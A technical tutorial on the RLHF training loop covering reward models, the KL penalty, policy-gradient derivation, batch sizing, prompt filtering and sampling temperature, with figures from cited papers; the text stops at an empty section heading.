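# The RLHF training loop: batching prompts, sampling and scoring responses, and computing KL-penalised advantages

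## What the loop does and which models it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as scores while the language model trains on a large set of prompts. Developers use RLHF for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can recognise one, such as writing a helpful reply or a faithful summary.

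The last stage is a loop that repeats hundreds or thousands of times in a full run. On each pass, the training program draws a batch of prompts, samples responses from the language model and scores them. It subtracts a penalty for drifting from the model's starting point, works out how much better or worse than expected each response did, and changes the weights so that better responses become more probable.

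### The models

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a response, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end-of-sequence (EOS) token or reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product soon becomes too small to store accurately, so the software uses natural logarithms. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has −4.61. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

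In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained. It is written π_θ, where θ is its weights, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The policy usually starts as a model already fine-tuned on written demonstrations. A frozen copy of this starting model, π_ref, is the reference model. During training, it only computes log-probabilities for text the policy generated, which the program uses to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference.

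The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs a single value. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs on pairs of summaries with the loss

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

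where y_w is the response the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one, E is the average over the comparisons, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 between two scores therefore means a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher one, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only gaps matter to this loss: adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. Because the scores have no natural zero, Stiennon and colleagues shifted them until the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

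Some versions of the loop add a value model, also called the critic, which predicts at each token the reward still to come. The program compares the actual reward with this prediction. Stiennon and colleagues initialized the value model with the reward model's weights and kept its parameters separate from the policy's, because in a shared network the early updates to the value predictions partly destroyed what the policy had learned in pretraining. A value model takes a lot of memory. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it as typically the same size as the policy, and unlike the reward and reference models, it also needs memory for gradients and optimizer state. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the policy and the reward model as the minimum for this stage. Adding the reference model and the value model brings the total to four.

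### The objective

The loop tries to maximise the expected score minus a charge for distance from the reference model:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The expectation runs over prompts x from the training set and responses y sampled from the policy. The coefficient β sets the price of distance. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much more probable the policy makes its own responses than the reference model does, on a log scale and averaged over those responses:

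KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ],  with y sampled from π_θ

Suppose only two next tokens are possible. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is then 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, although the log-ratio of a single response can be negative. Swapping the two distributions, so that the average is over the reference model's choices instead of the policy's, gives about 0.22.

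Because the divergence is an average of log-ratios, the program can charge each sampled response for its own log-ratio and get the right penalty on average. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the penalised reward in this form:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · [ log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

They gave three reasons for the penalty. It rewards the policy for keeping its responses varied, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style-writing tasks it also helped define the task, since the labellers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

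### The policy gradient

To improve J by gradient ascent, the program needs to know how a small change in the weights changes the expected reward. Drawing a token is a random, discrete step, so ordinary backpropagation cannot carry a gradient from the score back through it. The policy gradient avoids the problem by differentiating the probabilities of the responses. For one prompt, with R held fixed:

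∇E[R] = Σ_y R(x, y) · ∇π_θ(y|x)

= Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)

= E[ R(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ]

The second line uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π / π. The third line is an average over responses that the policy samples, so a program can estimate it from a batch. The update pushes up the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so its gradient is also a sum over tokens, and each token contributes to the update.

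This estimate is correct on average but noisy. If all responses to a prompt score between 5 and 7, every one of them gets a push upwards, including the worst, and the preference for the 7 over the 5 emerges only after many samples. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward helps. With b = 6 the response that scored 5 gets a push of −1 and the one that scored 7 gets +1. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the weights are:

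E[ b · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] = b · Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The argument requires that b not depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from, though it may depend on the prompt. The difference R − b is the advantage, and methods differ mainly in whether b comes from a value model or from the scores of other responses to the same prompt. R also depends on the weights, because the penalty contains π_θ. This adds the term −β · E[∇log π_θ(y|x)] to the gradient, which is zero by the same identity.

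### One pass through the loop

1. The program draws a batch of prompts from the dataset and stores their tokens. No model runs.
2. The policy generates one or more responses to each prompt, token by token, usually inside separate software built for fast generation. The program stores the response tokens and can also store the log-probabilities that the generation software computed.
3. The reward model reads each prompt together with its response. The program stores one score per response.
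4. The policy, the reference model and the value model, where there is one, each make a single forward pass over the finished text. The program stores two log-probabilities for every response token, one from the policy as it stood when the batch was collected (the old policy) and one from the reference model, along with any predicted values.
5. The program subtracts the KL penalty and the baseline and stores an advantage for each token. This is plain arithmetic on stored numbers, and no model runs.
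6. The policy runs forward and backward over the stored batch in one or more optimizer steps, with a limit on how far its token probabilities can profitably move from the old policy's. The value model trains alongside. The program then copies the new weights to the generation software and returns to the first step.

Descriptions of RLHF software divide this sequence in slightly different ways. *HybridFlow* (2024) groups it into generation, preparation and training, while *WeChat-YATT* (2025) separates the scoring from the other forward passes. Some algorithms also move the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss of the final step. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of the running time, since each new token needs another forward pass and some responses in a batch finish long after the others.

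### How the loop developed

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined the main parts of the loop in 2019. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that takes several clipped update steps on each batch. With 5,000 human comparisons, their model learned to continue stories in a requested style, and people preferred its text to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which the labels rewarded but was not quite what the researchers wanted. They suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

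Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising the labellers more closely and using larger models, up to 6.7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summarisation to the open-ended requests that OpenAI's customers submitted. The resulting InstructGPT models were trained on about 31,000 prompts and 256,000 sampled responses, with β set to 0.02. Labellers preferred the largest, with 175 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Training also worsened performance on some public benchmarks, but mixing pretraining updates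 into the loop recovered most of the loss.

Two later changes to the loop matter for reading the evidence. The first drops the value model and takes the baseline from several responses to the same prompt. The best-known method that does this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. The company DeepSeek used it again for DeepSeek-V3 and, at larger scale, for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The second change replaces the reward model with a verifiable reward, which is a score from a program or an answer key. In a typical case, from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the score is 1 if the response matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

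The changes to the baseline and to the source of the reward spread together, but they are independent. *OR Else* (2026) defines GRPO's advantages using reward-model scores, and a run with a value model can use an answer key. A paper that reports success with GRPO on mathematics has changed both relative to InstructGPT, so its result alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

### A reference configuration

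Most of the early runs came from inside OpenAI. The clearest public record of a complete run is *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced the Reddit summarisation work and released the code, checkpoints and training logs. It used open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size. The supervised stage used 116,722 posts with human summaries, and reward-model training used 92,858 comparisons. The loop then reused the posts from the supervised stage as prompts, with at most 512 tokens per prompt and 53 per response. A GPT-3.5 judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones nearly 80% of the time.

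| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000,000 | Responses sampled over the whole run, about 8.56 passes through the prompts |
| Batch size | 512 | Responses collected on each pass of the loop |
| Minibatches per batch | 1 | Pieces into which the batch is split for optimizer steps |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | How often the update reuses the same responses |
| β | 0.05 | Weight of the KL penalty |
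| Discount factor γ | 1.0 | Later rewards count in full |
| λ | 0.95 | How far advantages rely on observed rewards instead of the value model's predictions |
| Policy clipping | 0.2 | Limit on the incentive to move token probabilities within one batch |
| Value clipping | 0.2 | The corresponding limit for the value model |
| Value loss weight | 0.1 | Share of the value model's error in the total loss |
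| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | Below 1, sampling favours the more probable tokens |
| Optimizer | AdamW, learning rate 0.000003, linear schedule | Size of each weight change |

The figures give about 1,950 collected batches and 7,800 optimizer steps. These settings are useful as a historical reference but a poor default for a new run, because they suit responses of a few dozen tokens, one response per prompt and a value model. λ, for instance, is not used in methods without a value model. Even the early runs differed on some settings. Ouyang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and made one pass over each batch.

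### Learned and verifiable rewards

Much of the recent evidence about the loop comes from mathematics and code, where a program scores the responses. Some of it may not hold for a learned reward model, especially the findings about the KL penalty. Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code to reasoning tasks turn the penalty off. An answer key stays correct however far the policy moves from its starting point, but a reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and its scores can be badly wrong outside that range.

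Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues show the result, called over-optimisation. The policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and earned higher penalised rewards, yet the GPT-3.5 judge preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The text had degenerated into long strings of words without spaces. Both runs used the penalty. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, but the reward model overrated the policy's text by enough to outweigh this. A successful run on mathematics with β at zero is therefore weak evidence that a run against a reward model can do without the penalty. Evidence that longer training keeps helping should be treated with the same caution.

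Answer-key scores and reward-model scores are also distributed differently. When an answer key marks every response to a prompt right, or every one wrong, the scores are equal, so a group baseline gives every response an advantage of zero. Results on filtering out such prompts address a problem that is rare with reward models, because two different responses almost never get exactly the same score. With reward models, however, small gaps between scores may be noise. In the reproduction, the reward models agreed with people on only 63% to 69% of held-out comparisons, depending on model size. A method that rescales every group to the same spread, as GRPO does, can then magnify this noise.

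The meaning of longer responses also depends on the reward. Growing length may reflect useful extra reasoning in a mathematics run and padding in a run on human preferences. An answer key gives a correct solution the same mark at any length, but people's preferences are less neutral about length, and a model trained on them can pick up the bias. Stiennon and colleagues calculated that length explained about a third of the lead their largest feedback-trained model had over its supervised counterpart.

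Findings about the steps between scoring a response and updating the model are more likely to carry over. The derivation of the policy gradient doesn't depend on where R comes from, and a mismatch between generation and training software distorts token probabilities under either kind of reward. The size of such an effect may still differ, since reasoning responses can run to thousands of tokens and the summaries in the reproduction were at most 53 tokens long.

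## Choosing prompts and setting the batch size

Each pass of the loop begins by sampling prompts. The number of prompts and the number of responses to each determine how much data each weight update is based on. Papers and configuration files use "batch size" for several different quantities, and confusing them makes runs look more or less similar than they are.

### What "batch size" counts

The program draws P prompts and samples G responses to each, for a batch of P × G responses. It can take one optimizer step on the whole batch, or split it into equal minibatches and take one step on each. The training batch size, B, is the number of responses used in each optimizer step, so B is P × G without a split and P × G / 4 with four minibatches.

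A GPU often lacks the memory to process all B responses at once. The program then splits them into micro-batches of a few responses each, adds up their gradients, and updates the model's weights once at the end. If the program scales each micro-batch's gradient by its share of the full batch, the sum equals the gradient from one large pass, apart from rounding. The micro-batch size therefore affects memory and speed but not what the model learns.

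The summarisation run by Huang and colleagues had P = 512 and G = 1 and took each optimizer step on a whole batch. Its 1,000,000 responses made 1,953 full batches, and four passes over each gave 7,812 optimizer steps. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a mathematics run from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also has a prompt batch of 512, but with 16 responses to each prompt. The resulting 8,192 responses are split into 16 minibatches of 512, with one optimizer step on each. "Batch size 512" therefore describes both runs, and both take each optimizer step on 512 responses, but the DAPO run collects 16 times as many responses in each round of sampling.

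Learning curves plotted against optimizer steps are misleading when runs use different batch sizes. After 100 steps, a run with B = 512 has trained on 51,200 responses and one with B = 2,048 has trained on 204,800. The run with the larger batch will usually look better even if it learns less from each response. Plotting the curves against responses or hours allows a fair comparison.

### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

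The gradient computed from a batch is an estimate that varies with the prompts and responses drawn. This variation is called gradient noise. Averaging over B independent responses divides the variance by B, so the typical error shrinks as 1/√B, and halving it takes four times as many responses. Once the estimate is close to the true gradient, averaging over more responses uses more compute but improves the estimate very little.

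The critical batch size marks roughly where this happens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, use an empirical formula from McCandlish and colleagues' 2018 work on large-batch training:

K(B) = K_min · (1 + B_crit / B)

K is the number of optimizer steps needed to reach a chosen score, and K_min is the number needed with an unlimited batch. Multiplying K by the batch size B gives the number of responses needed, N = K_min · (B + B_crit). Suppose K_min is 100 and B_crit is 1,000. A batch of 250 then needs 500 steps and 125,000 responses, a batch of 1,000 needs 200 steps and 200,000 responses, and a batch of 4,000 needs 125 steps and 500,000 responses. Going from 250 to 1,000 saves 300 steps and takes 75,000 more responses, while going from 1,000 to 4,000 saves only 75 steps and takes 300,000 more.

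A larger batch also needs a larger learning rate. For Adam and its variants, the optimizers in most of these runs, the usual starting point is the square-root rule:

η(B) = η₀ · √(B / B₀)

Under the square-root rule, going from 128 to 512 prompts at a fixed G quadruples B and doubles the learning rate η, for example from 0.000001 to 0.000002. The rule works because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. While noise dominates, that size shrinks as 1/√B, so the useful part of each step grows as η√B. N responses allow N/B steps, so total progress is proportional to η√B · N/B, or ηN/√B, which stays constant only if η grows as √B. When noise no longer dominates, the typical size stops shrinking and the useful part of each step depends on η alone. Progress per response then falls as the batch grows, even if η follows the rule.

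Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, compared this square-root rule with two alternatives. They found a learning rate of 0.000001 that worked well with a batch of 1,024 responses, then increased the batch to 8,192. Keeping the same rate slowed learning, and raising it eightfold, in proportion to the batch, made training unstable. The square-root rule, which gives a rate of about 0.0000028, worked best.

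### When a larger batch saves time

On a fixed set of GPUs, the time to reach a target score is N/q, where N is the number of responses needed and q is the number the system handles per hour. A larger batch saves time only if it raises q by a larger factor than it raises N.

Li and colleagues, at Tencent, measured both by training the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems. They had removed problems that the model always or never solved, and they scored responses against an answer key. They kept G at 8, varied P from 64 to 4,096, set the learning rate by the square-root rule, and took one optimizer step per batch. The target was 77% average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

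| P | Learning rate (millionths) | Optimizer steps | Responses | Hours | Responses per hour, relative to P = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.71 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.56 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.90 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.41 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.54 | 1.25 |
| 512 | 2.00 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.77 | 1.36 |
| 1,024 | 2.83 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.42 | 1.41 |
| 2,048 | 4.00 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.68 | 1.30 |
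| 4,096 | 5.66 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.00 | 1.36 |
| 256, rate not raised | 1.00 | 100 | 204,800 | 16.93 | 1.17 |

For batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts, the curves of accuracy against number of responses are nearly the same. The two largest batches need 60% more responses than the reference run at P = 128. The fastest run, at 1,024 prompts, took 29% less time than the reference. Doubling the batch without raising the learning rate required 67% more responses and 42% more time, even though the GPUs produced responses faster.

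The table's figures are approximate because it gives one run per setting and accuracy was available only at intervals. The 256-prompt run is counted as reaching the target at a checkpoint that scored 76.72%, slightly below it. Li and colleagues place the true crossing between 0.50 and 0.67 of the reference run's steps, so the run needed up to a third more responses than the reference. The run with the unchanged rate needed 50% to 67% more. Raising the rate clearly helped, but perhaps by less than the table suggests. The 29% saving is more reliable, because the 1,024-prompt run did pass the target.

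Checking how the gradient's length changes with batch size takes less compute than a full sweep. When noise dominates, doubling the batch should shrink the gradient to about 0.71 of its previous length. This roughly held up to 1,024 prompts. Between 2,048 and 4,096 prompts, the gradient shrank only to 0.82 of its previous length, which suggests that further averaging was removing less noise.

A second experiment used PPO with one response per prompt on an internal Tencent model. The curves coincided from 256 to 2,048 responses per update and separated at 4,096. In the GRPO experiment, the curves coincided up to 8,192 responses, so a critical batch size found on one task and model is a poor guide to another. The value model's gradient barely shrank as the batch grew, which suggests that the value model may need a different batch size from the policy.

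The gain in speed comes from generation. To produce each new token, a GPU must read the model's weights from memory. When few responses are in progress, this reading takes most of the time, and additional responses add little time because they share the same read. In the PPO experiment, collecting 256 responses took 39 seconds and collecting 1,024 took 68, a 2.29-fold rise in throughput. If collection time consists of a fixed part and a part proportional to the batch, the fixed part is about 29 seconds. Larger batches don't speed up the update stage in this way. In the GRPO runs, doubling P from 128 to 256 raised update time from 101 to 209 seconds.

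The 2.29-fold figure covers generation alone, and the GRPO runs gained at most 1.36-fold at that stage. Both experiments generated responses asynchronously, with twice as many in progress as an update needed, so a system that waits for each batch may show different gains.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A batch of PG responses can be split in different ways between P prompts and G responses per prompt. Cheng and colleagues studied this split by fixing the total number of responses, C = P × G × steps, and varying P, G and the number of steps. Their main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, scoring responses against an answer key. The starting model solved the 6,000 easy problems 30% to 60% of the time and the 5,000 hard ones at most one time in 16. P ranged from 32 to 1,024 and G from 8 to 2,048. The study, including checks on two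 other models, took about 120,000 GPU-hours.

At small budgets a small G gave the best validation accuracy, because it left enough responses for many optimizer steps. The best G rose with the budget and then levelled off. On the easy set with 32 prompts per batch, it stopped rising at 512, and 2,048 responses per prompt brought no further gain. On the hard set it levelled off earlier, and G = 512 ended with lower accuracy than smaller groups. Cheng and colleagues suggest that large groups on hard problems use too much of the budget on problems the model still can't solve, while smaller groups leave more steps for those within reach.

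P mattered less than G. Changing G moved validation accuracy by up to 9.2% on the easy set and 3.1% on the hard set, while changing P moved it by up to 1.9% and 2.2%. The paper's advice is to choose G according to the compute budget, use the smallest P that trains stably, and use the remaining compute for more training steps. The best G also depends on what the run is meant to improve. On easy problems, larger groups mainly raised the share solved in all four attempts, while on hard problems they mainly raised the share solved at least once in four.

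A larger group also gives a more precise baseline, but this doesn't seem to be why it helps. Cheng and colleagues sampled 256 responses per prompt, computed the advantages from all of them, and trained on a random 64. This worked about as well as sampling only 64, and worse than training on all 256. They credit the gain from training on all 256 to broader exploration, but that run also averaged its gradient over four times as many responses, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

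Their other explanation is interference, in which progress on some problems undoes progress on others. With the same compute on the easy set, groups of 8 left more problems that the model solved almost always or almost never than groups of 128 did.

In their main sweep, Cheng and colleagues used a KL penalty and an entropy bonus on easy problems but neither on hard ones, so the two sets of runs differed in more than difficulty. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its token probabilities spread out. In earlier tests, using both terms gave the best results on the easy set, since without enough entropy the policy settled on a narrow range of responses too early. On the hard set, the combination destabilised training, and removing both terms worked better. Cheng and colleagues blame the entropy bonus for runaway entropy and response length, and say that a KL penalty can delay the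 instability. They also report that the trends in G hold with or without the two terms if training stays stable. These findings about the KL penalty, like others from training against an answer key, may not hold with a reward model.

Li and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about G. They compared 128 prompts with 8 responses each against 64 prompts with 16, and 256 prompts with 8 against 128 with 16. The two settings in each pair had the same PG and reached roughly the same accuracy after the same number of responses. They concluded that PG is the batch size that matters.

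Much of the difference comes from how the two studies count responses. Groups that are all right or all wrong have zero advantages and are wasted. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G:

| Chance of solving the problem | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 2% or 98% | 85% | 72% | 27% |

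Cheng and colleagues count every response toward the budget, which gives larger groups an advantage because they waste fewer responses. Li and colleagues count only the responses left after a filter removes groups with equal scores, so their comparison leaves out this advantage. They also tested only G = 8 and G = 16, over about 123,000 responses, while Cheng and colleagues' budgets run into the millions. At small budgets, Cheng and colleagues also favour small groups.

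One result seems to conflict with the idea that only PG matters. With PG fixed at 8,192 on the easy set, Cheng and colleagues found that the best G rose with the number of steps. Wasted groups can't explain this result early in training, since a problem with a 30% pass rate produces equal scores in only 6% of groups of eight. They could explain it later, when the policy solves many problems nearly every time. Interference is the other possible explanation. Distinguishing the two would require long runs that compare G = 8 with, say, G = 128 at equal PG, counting only the responses the update uses. Until then, a G of 8 or 16 is sensible for a short run with an answer key, and larger groups are worth testing in a long run with thousands of problems.

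### The evidence with a learned reward

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained the 9-billion-parameter model GLM4-9B using PPO with G set to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt. Their reward models were trained on both human preferences and right-or-wrong labels. Most of the improvement came as G rose from 1 to 4. The starting model averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the trained policy averaged 52.3 with 4 responses and 53.0 with 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, it averaged 53.5 and 53.6. On AlignBench, which tests general alignment with people's preferences, performance dropped noticeably at 16. They recommend 4 or 8 responses per prompt.

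The training batch in these runs grew with G, from 128 to 2,048 responses, so the runs with 16 responses per prompt used far more compute for little gain. Part of the plateau could come from the learning rate, which Hou and colleagues describe as constant. If they didn't raise it for the larger batches, the model probably learned less from each response in those runs than it could have.

Adding prompts also helped little. With more than 200,000 prompts available, the reward-model score kept rising during training, but results on most reasoning benchmarks levelled off early. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model are the cause. If so, neither a larger G nor more prompts would remove the limit.

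### Which prompts to draw

The training program usually shuffles the prompts, uses each one once, and reshuffles them for the next pass. Shuffling matters because averaging over a batch removes noise only to the extent that the samples are independent. Without it, a batch from a sorted file might contain prompts on only one topic and push the weights towards that topic.

Reusing prompts is less wasteful than repeating examples in supervised training, because the policy writes new responses each time. The summarisation run went through its posts more than eight times. But reuse has limits. When Cheng and colleagues cut the easy set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size G fell from 512 to 256, and larger groups led to overfitting.

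When responses are scored against an answer key, a prompt's difficulty largely determines how much it contributes to training. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of the gradient from a group of responses under GRPO, assuming that right responses all push the weights in one direction and wrong ones in another. For right-or-wrong scores, the estimate is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right responses in the group. This expression equals 0.5 when half the responses are right, 0.3 when 10% or 90% are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

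As the policy improves, more groups contain only correct responses, so fewer prompts in each batch contribute to the update. *DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling to deal with this. The program keeps drawing prompts and sampling responses, discards groups that are all right or all wrong, and updates the policy only when the batch is full. Dynamic sampling was the last of five changes added to a GRPO run, and it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five. It might have a different effect without the other four changes.

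Discarded groups still take time to generate. Kim and colleagues propose Pilot-Commit to reduce that time. For a 14-billion-parameter model, each step begins with 384 prompts and 16 trial responses to each. The program keeps prompts with a pass rate between 12.5% and 75% and samples 48 more responses for 128 of them. The range extends closer to 0% than to 100% because problems tend to become easier during training, so a hard prompt may soon become useful, while a nearly solved one will soon have little use. This makes 12,288 responses per step, compared with 8,192 for plain GRPO and 24,576 for dynamic sampling with three times as many prompts as the update needs.

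Combining the responses each method needed to reach a common accuracy with the average time per step gives these approximate totals:

| Method | Responses | Optimizer batches | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4.10 million | 500 | 34 |
| Dynamic sampling | 4.92 million | 200 | 25 |
| Pilot-Commit | 2.15 million | 175 | 15 |

Dynamic sampling needs more responses than GRPO but less time, because generating a larger batch is more efficient and each update improves the model more. Kim and colleagues always oversample by a factor of three, whereas *DAPO* describes sampling only until the batch is full, so their comparison may overstate how much generation dynamic sampling needs. The gain from Pilot-Commit also depends on G, the number of responses per prompt. When G was 64 or 128, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit. When G was 16, where the trial takes half of each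 group, it needed 1.0 to 1.4 times as many. Some trial responses come from slightly older weights, because the program overlaps the two stages to save time.

*Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (Zong, Wang and Jiang, 2026) uses results from earlier passes instead of a trial. Its method, CERO, counts the right responses, a, and wrong responses, b, for each prompt, starting both counts at 1. It estimates the value of more responses as ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1)). The estimate is 0.17 for a new prompt. After eight responses, it is 0.23 if four were right and 0.08 if all were right. CERO lowers the priority of prompts that have already had many responses, then compares each prompt's priority with a threshold that rises when the run uses its budget too quickly. Prompts above the threshold get the maximum number of responses, and the others get none.

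On four models trained on mathematics, CERO's average accuracy was 1.5 to 6.0 points higher than GRPO's, and it led in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Its weakness is that the policy changes while the counts accumulate. If the policy fails a problem 32 times early in training and later solves it in four of eight attempts, the pass rate estimated from the counts is only 12%. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee assumes a fixed value for each prompt.

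### How filtering changes what the model learns

Groups whose responses all have the same score contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so replacing them makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected direction. But if the loss also has a KL or entropy term, dropping a group removes that term for its prompt, including any KL penalty for drifting.

A difficulty threshold changes the direction of the gradient. A group with 14 right responses out of 16 gives a useful gradient, but Pilot-Commit would discard it and shift training towards harder problems. Training too heavily on hard problems can cause forgetting. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, accuracy on easier problems fell sharply. Making half the training set easy problems prevented most of the loss, with slightly worse results on the hard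 ones. Adding problems that the model already solved 60% to 90% of the time didn't help and sometimes hurt.

Pilot-Commit also permanently removes a prompt once all its trial responses are correct. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the responses per step by 23% with almost no change in accuracy. Kim and colleagues checked whether solved prompts stay solved in an ordinary GRPO run. Of the prompts the model solved every time on the second pass, 81.2% were still fully solved on the third. Permanent removal would have hidden the decline on the rest, but retesting a sample of removed prompts from time to time would reveal it.

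The evidence for both adaptive methods comes only from mathematics problems with an answer key, and Kim and colleagues name learned rewards as the most immediate open problem. Since reward-model scores almost never tie, a filter would have to select prompts with a wide spread of scores instead. That spread can come from real differences in quality or from errors in the reward model, so favouring these prompts may concentrate training where the scores are least reliable.

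## Sampling the responses

At each position in a response, the policy outputs a number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The generation software turns the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function and draws one token v at random:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

T is the sampling temperature. At T = 1, the software samples from the policy's distribution unchanged. A lower temperature favours tokens that were already probable, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even.

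### How temperature and truncation change the distribution

Some runs also cut off the improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the other tokens to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. Suppose the policy is continuing "The sky is" and has a vocabulary of only four tokens:

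| Next token | Logit | T = 1.0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0, top-k 2 | T = 1.0, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 0.644 | 0.763 | 0.731 | 0.665 |
| grey | 1 | 0.237 | 0.183 | 0.269 | 0.245 |
| clear | 0 | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.090 |
| green | −1 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

H = −Σ_v p(v) · log p(v)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Here it is 0.95 nats at temperature 1.0 and 0.70 nats at temperature 0.7. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability and 1.39 if all four tokens were equally likely.

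### Matching the log-probabilities to the sampler

The policy gradient is an average over responses drawn from the distribution that the program is training, so if the generation software samples at a temperature of 0.7, the training software must also divide its logits by 0.7 before it computes log-probabilities. The log-probability of "clear" is then −3.13, compared with −2.44 from the undivided logits.

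Without the division, a baseline no longer cancels out. Suppose every sampled token gets an advantage of +1, so none did better than another. The average update should be zero. A gradient step on one sampled token changes that token's logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability under the policy, and changes every other token's logit in proportion to minus its probability. Averaged over tokens sampled at temperature 0.7, the change in each logit is proportional to the sampler's probability minus the policy's, which is +0.119 for "blue", −0.054 for "grey", −0.043 for "clear" and −0.022 for "green". The policy becomes more concentrated even though the reward favoured no token. With an advantage of −1, the signs flip and the policy becomes flatter.

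Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove that this direction is general. Under top-k, top-p or a temperature below 1, a positive constant in the advantages lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. Temperatures above 1 reverse both effects. In an informal test with a learned reward model, Huang and colleagues left out the division by temperature, and the KL divergence rose faster than expected while performance got worse.

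Wang and colleagues read the code of 19 training programs and found that 13 divide the training logits by the sampling temperature and five don't, so this is worth checking before a run. One of the five, ROLL, samples by default at temperature 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50. The recorded log-probabilities can also be wrong, because vLLM, a widely used generation program, by default returns them as they were before temperature and truncation. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, Pan (2026) switched vLLM to the "processed" setting, which returns the probabilities that the tokens were drawn with.

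### Why truncation is harder to correct

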